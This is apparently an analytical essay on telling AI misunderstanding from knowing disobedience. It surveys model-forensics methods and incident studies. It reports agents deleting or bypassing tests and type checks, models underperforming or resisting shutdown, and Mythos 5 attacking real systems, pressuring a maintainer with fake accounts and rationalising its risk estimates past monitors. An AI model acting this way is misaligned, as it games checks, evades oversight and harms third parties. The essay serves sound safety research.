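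Chalmers discusses a good test case, in which researchers altered the network GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Yet when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. Does it believe that the tower is in Rome? Dennett thinks that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy written before Dennett's essay was published, similarly holds that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories.

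When an agent fails to follow instructions, the pattern of its failures matters most. If it always keeps the notes when told to "tidy" and always deletes them when told to "clean up", the best interpretation is that it takes the two instructions to mean different things, and a user who means the same by both can learn to avoid one. If its behaviour changes with every small change in punctuation, no interpretation predicts what it will do, and an interpretationist should say that it did not understand the instruction at all.

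When a model plays a character, the model and the character need separate interpretations. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to be a pirate and then asks which port the printer uses. The pirate answers "Tortuga". The character has misunderstood the question, but the model probably has not, since the joke depends on both meanings of "port". To check, the user could ask the model to drop the act and answer again. If it then names the right socket, the best explanation of the whole conversation is that the model understood the question and was trying to amuse. If it still talks about harbours, the model itself may have misunderstood.

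A model's explanation is misleading when it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, but it had actually used a mix of shortcuts. People do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position.

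An interpretationist can say that Claude understood the sum but was wrong about how it had added the numbers. The correct answers support the first claim, and the view doesn't require a system to know how it works. But the case is awkward for an interpreter who, like Davidson's, has only behaviour to go on. Such an interpreter would charitably guess that Claude used the method taught in school, and Claude said that it did. The evidence against that guess came from inside the network, which Chalmers's version of the procedure includes among its inputs. The agent that deleted the interview notes may likewise say that it took "tidy" to mean keeping only finished work. That statement is more behaviour to interpret, and what the agent does with the next folder is better evidence of how it understood the word.

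## Telling misunderstanding from knowing disobedience

The agent that deleted the interview notes may have misread "tidy", or it may have known that the user wanted the notes and deleted them anyway. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate such cases, classes a harmful act as a mistake if the system did not realise it was doing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew the act went against what the user wanted and went ahead.

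Mistakes in this sense include false beliefs and execution errors as well as misunderstandings. Misalignment requires an agent to knowingly act against someone, not just to have a bad goal. An agent that wants as few files as possible, but has never considered whether the user would mind, does not meet this condition.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying only to make the system run faster, the post suggests that a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. The user with the untidy folder has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a clearer instruction will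 correct a misreading of "tidy" but gives no new information to an agent that already knew what the user wanted.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers public reports of AI systems apparently working against their users. Some involve coding agents that deleted files nobody asked them to delete, where it is hard to tell a mistake from knowing disobedience. The study gives an incident a lower score when an ordinary explanation is at least as plausible as scheming, and its classifier treats unclear cases as errors. This is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it will miss any disobedience that looks like incompetence. The study predicts that incompetence will become a less convincing explanation as models improve. That is probably true for instructions that any competent reader would understand, but less true for "delete the old backups", because general ability alone doesn't reveal what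 a particular user means by "old".

### Loopholes and understanding without compliance

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make sure that a program passes all its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. It may have misunderstood, thinking that those tests were out of date and that the developer wanted them gone. Or it may have known that the developer wanted the program repaired, and deleted the tests because that was easier and arguably fit the wording of the request. In the second case, it exploited a loophole by acting on a reading it knew was unintended. This is misalignment by the definition above, but from the outside it looks exactly like a misunderstanding.

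Clarifying an instruction works less well against loopholes than against misunderstandings. "Don't delete any tests" corrects the agent that thought the tests were out of date, but the agent exploiting a loophole may keep the tests and rewrite them so that they can't fail.

It is hard to tell whether an agent has misunderstood an instruction or is knowingly disobeying it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, had to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5 better at maths in general. Kimi had a set of problems for checking its progress, and it often wrote the answers into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers conclude that Kimi had shown poor judgement and had not been gaming the test. That may be right, but Kimi could also have inferred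 from having to write the notes that somebody cared about this, which could have deterred a model that had known all along that it was breaking the rules.

Sometimes a model thinks the tester wants it to use a loophole. Researchers who studied Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it often treated test environments as puzzles to solve by unconventional means. A model that sincerely believes the tester has invited it to find a trick has misunderstood the tester. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated flagrantly on puzzles, and changes to the prompt did little to stop it, but most of the cheating stopped when its opponent was human. The model evidently responded to some difference between cheating on a puzzle and cheating a person, but the result doesn't show whether it thought cheating on a puzzle was permitted.

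A system may also understand an instruction perfectly and have no motivation to follow it, just as a smoker can explain the warning on a packet accurately and then light a cigarette. Writers on AI safety have long warned that a very capable system might work out exactly what its makers meant and have no inclination to do it. Better comprehension would not help with such a system, and might make matters worse, because finding a reading that fits the words of an instruction but defeats its purpose requires a good grasp of both.

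Developers train language models to act on the instructions they understand, so in current models understanding and compliance usually go together. Only experiments can show how strongly training links the two.

### How model forensics works

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Model Incrimination*, built six environments in which models do something worrying and looked for reliable ways to find out why. They and others now call this kind of investigation model forensics. It goes roughly as follows:

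1. Read the chain of thought from many runs and list the explanations that it suggests.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts would happen if one feature of the prompt or the environment were different.
3. Change that feature, leave everything else alone, and run the model many times.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change.

Nobody can check the result against a model's true motive, so Singh and colleagues rely on agreement between experiments that would go wrong in different ways.

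A few runs are not enough. If a behaviour occurs in 13% of runs, the probability that 20 runs contain no instance of it is

0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06,

so 20 clean runs would be only moderate evidence that a change had made a difference. After 100 clean runs, the probability that nothing had changed and the researchers were merely lucky would be negligible.

An earlier write-up by Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz shows why reading the chain of thought is only a first step. They asked Kimi K2.5 to make a company's funding pitch as compelling as possible, and left it to discover that the company's main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed its concerns in the email to investors. Many people would approve, so knowingly departing from an instruction is not always wrong. The model gave legal, financial and ethical reasons, often several at once, and ethics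 was not the reason it cited most often. Yet when the researchers removed the ethical content from the documents, the disclosure rate fell to 35%, a much larger drop than any other single change produced.

The same experiment showed that changing only one factor at a time can hide that factor's effect. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the researchers had removed several stronger influences. A factor can also seem to matter because changing it has altered something else. For instance, deleting the ethical content from a legal review might also make the document look less important.

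Investigations of this kind have often cleared the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour with what it calls benign explanations, and some of them are plain misunderstandings. DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading a document about the consequences of scoring too well, because it often took the document as an instruction to do badly. Claude Opus 4.5 was shown planted search results and invented different ones, apparently because it took the planted results as an attempt to manipulate it.

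Others on the list are benign only in a weaker sense. Claude Mythos Preview used methods its users would not have endorsed, and the explanation was that its drive to finish the task outweighed the risks. That explanation rules out a secret agenda but doesn't show that the model misunderstood anyone.

### A coding model that skipped the repairs

The best worked example again involves Kimi K2 Thinking. A user asks it to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The check looks for type errors, which are places where the code uses one kind of data but needs another. The library already contains many type errors, so the check stops the change from being saved. Kimi can either fix them all or bypass the check, which violates its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, often after remarks in its chain of thought like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

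The researchers tested three predictions.

| Possible explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi wanted to avoid the effort | With fewer errors to repair, workarounds become steadily rarer | They did |
| Kimi thought that it was not supposed to repair the errors | Asked about the case in the third person, it sometimes advises against repairing them | It never did |
| Kimi knew that the user would disapprove | After a workaround, it more often picks a narrow review that would miss what it did | It did not |

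The fall in workarounds fits both laziness and a misreading. An agent that thought "the user can't have meant me to rewrite half the library" would be as likely as a lazy one to skip the repairs when there were hundreds and make them when there were three. Kimi recognised that the errors needed repairing whenever it was asked about the case in the third person, which counts against a misreading. But a model that gives the right verdict when asked may not have had it in mind halfway through the task, just as GPT-4o could recognise that a word did not rhyme after writing it.

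The search for concealment is less informative. Hiding the workaround would have been strong evidence that Kimi knew the user would object, but many people knowingly break rules without hiding it. An employee who openly leaves early every Friday may still understand the working hours. The researchers add that Kimi may have recognised the choice of review as a test, found it confusing, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

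They conclude that Kimi's laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warn that they could easily be wrong. Kimi sometimes justified itself with remarks such as "My approach is more proper than the user's", which count against their conclusion because a model that writes this has noticed that the user asked for something else. Kimi may still have expected the user to agree on reflection. In that case, it knew it was departing from the instruction but didn't know it was departing from what the user wanted.

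### Models that did not shut down at once

Clarifying an instruction should stop disobedience that comes from misunderstanding, but not disobedience that is deliberate. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) applied this test to a result that had caused some alarm. The research group Palisade had reported that several models interfered with a shutdown that would have prevented them from finishing a set of maths problems. Some people read this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

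The DeepMind researchers built a similar environment. Partway through the problems, they notified Gemini 2.5 Pro that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
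| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate sounds worse than it is, because nobody had yet told the model what to do about a shutdown, and the strict definition counted an attempt to hand in its answers early as a failure to comply. The 84% rate is more interesting, because in the other 16% of episodes the model was explicitly told to comply and did something else, sometimes trying to prevent the shutdown.

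The model's chain of thought in those episodes always mentioned the need to finish the task or avoid losing work, and in 89% of them it also raised the question of whether the notice was part of the real challenge. A commenter found this hard to excuse, since a pupil told to let go of the pen if someone came to take it would not normally hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, most players will assume that getting around the announcement is the puzzle. On that account, the model misunderstood the purpose of the notice.

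A more serious objection in the same discussion was that the clearer instruction may have outweighed a motive without removing it. A model could see that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, give that some weight, and still obey once the instruction was forceful enough. This would produce the same jump from 84% to 100% as confusion alone. The objector expected models to reason this way about many goals besides maths problems, and doubted that developers could forbid every harmful consequence one instruction at a time.

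The researcher who replied distinguished two motives for resisting shutdown. A model may resist because shutdown would interrupt its task, or because training has given it a standing preference for its own survival. Instruction-following and a drive to finish the task are together enough to explain the results. A survival drive might also exist, but this environment provides no evidence of one. The researchers accepted that their wording was a stopgap and that resistance could return in a modified setting. The objector was not reassured, because a model that works out afresh with each task that staying on is useful could be about as dangerous as one with a standing preference for staying on. The researcher who replied thought it mattered a great deal whether a plainly worded constraint would hold, since such constraints should become easier to state as models get better at understanding them.

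The two sides disagree less about Gemini than about the future, and the data fit both accounts. The warning about a replacement was meant to provoke any survival drive, but the researchers added it to the version in which compliance was already 100%, where a weak drive could easily have stayed hidden. Adding it to the 84% version would have been a more sensitive test. The shutdown that came after the task is better evidence, because the model complied every time without the strengthened instruction. A thousand episodes without a failure suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3%, since

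(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So the study makes a strong survival drive in these models unlikely. It doesn't establish that the 16% were misunderstandings, because a model that reads the instruction correctly but gives slightly too much weight to its maths would behave the same way.

### Exercises that reached real systems

In 2026, the question arose outside the laboratory. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

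In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded that what Claude said did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now called the behaviour misaligned and named two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify a course of action. This use of "misaligned" is broader than the one above, because a model can have either fault without knowing that it is acting against anyone's wishes.

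The three cases that Anthropic examined closely turned out to be quite different.

| Model | What it made of its situation | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation | Said more often that the target might be real, but acted about as often as before |
| An internal research model | Ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet | Stopped when it realised the truth, though in most reruns it carried on |
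| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | Attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack |

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, which published harmful software where strangers could install it. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified it as real in about 1% of cases. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but for some reason did not do so during the incident.

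They also reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the forbidden step in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking that step, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

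In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during an exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm. In an August report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

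AISI then replayed the scenario in a simulation. In October, it reported that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack (AISI, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The report also describes similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

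A replay has a weakness as a test of this because the person in it was not real, so a model that disbelieved what it read was correct. Disbelief alone doesn't explain why the model so often said, when asked, that people would come to harm. But its answer to a direct question may differ from whatever guided its actions, and Anthropic found that a blunt enough statement stopped the same model in a different scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

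### Misunderstanding, recklessness or both

A hunter who fires at a rustling bush may sincerely believe that a deer is behind it. If it turns out to be a walker, the hunter was mistaken about what was there and also reckless to fire without looking. A sincere belief doesn't rule out recklessness, which concerns how much certainty the hunter required before firing.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to having misunderstood its instructions. The real company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and the model took the name to mean the real company, much as the chatbot took "United" to mean the wrong club. The people who wrote the prompt share the blame because they had not said what was off limits. Evidence about authorisation changed what the model did, as we would expect if it had misread its instructions. The model was still reckless, because it knew that the company was real and almost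 never questioned whether the exercise included it.

Mythos 5 did not obviously misread its instructions. At one point it reasoned that the step it was considering would be unacceptable against the real internet, then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. So it understood the limit. If it was sincere, its error was a false belief about its surroundings, which its makers had caused by telling it that it had no internet access. That belief excuses what it did in the first hour better than what it did later, after evidence had accumulated that the internet was real.

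One way to find out how much a false belief contributed to a behaviour is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. By this test, Mythos 5's stated belief explains rather little. Moderate evidence changed what it said but not what it did, and it stopped only when it was nearly certain of doing harm. A system with that threshold is reckless even if it is honestly mistaken about the odds.

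Its own estimates lead to the same verdict. Asked for the probability that its target was real, Mythos 5 at one point answered 5%. Suppose that breaking into a real company does 1,000 units of harm and that finishing the exercise is worth 10. The expected harm is then

0.05 × 1,000 = 50,

five times what the exercise is worth. When the investigators asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, which would still make the expected harm at least as large as the benefit. It also said that the step in question was only preparation. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, the same challenge made it retreat to the claim that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

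When a system lowers a probability estimate because somebody has pointed out that the estimate is inconvenient, its behavior is hard to describe as a misunderstanding. It doesn't quite fit the definition of misalignment either, since that requires the system to know that it is acting against what people want. People do something similar when they leave a letter from the bank unopened to avoid knowing what it says. Harmful acts of this kind don't fit naturally under either mistakes or misalignment, and they may be among the more common cases. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being misleading, and no attempt to hide what it had done. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an independent investigation is useful, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to conduct one.

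### Why the diagnosis may stay uncertain

The same act can have many different motives, so investigators have to rerun the situation in which it happened. To do that, they need a full record of the conversation and of the files as they were at the time, which companies don't always keep. If the model used live websites, nobody can restore the original situation exactly.

Most explanations come from the chain of thought, which may mislead. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when it believed its answer was private (27% versus 13%). Anthropic also tested new monitoring systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If a model's reasoning were hidden or no longer legible, investigators would lose much of the evidence they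 start from.

Misunderstanding would be harder to tell from knowing disobedience if the model were skilled at deception. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a competent misaligned model would choose moments when its act could pass for an accident. The researchers suggest practising on pairs of cases that look identical. In one version they tried, a model pays a friend back and also, on secret instructions, sends money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The researchers then take an innocent run and edit the record so that the friend's address has the wrong letter throughout. Both models appear to have paid the wrong person, but a good method should incriminate only the first. Nobody has yet shown that current methods can do this reliably.

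A model may also have had no single idea of what it was doing. According to the post, the neuroscientist and AI researcher Jack Lindsey suggests that one part of a network might drive an action while another represents the same action as wrong, or that a model might hold a belief while processing one word but not the next. The researchers therefore use "motivation" for any simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations, much as Dennett would.

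Mythos 5's behaviour partly supports this worry. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier. Investigators also paused the record at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided on its plan, up to 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it carried out the plan, more than a thousand actions later, almost none were. The figure rose again to about 40% after software condensed the earlier part of the record to save space. Whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing may therefore depend on whether the question is about its decision or its later actions.
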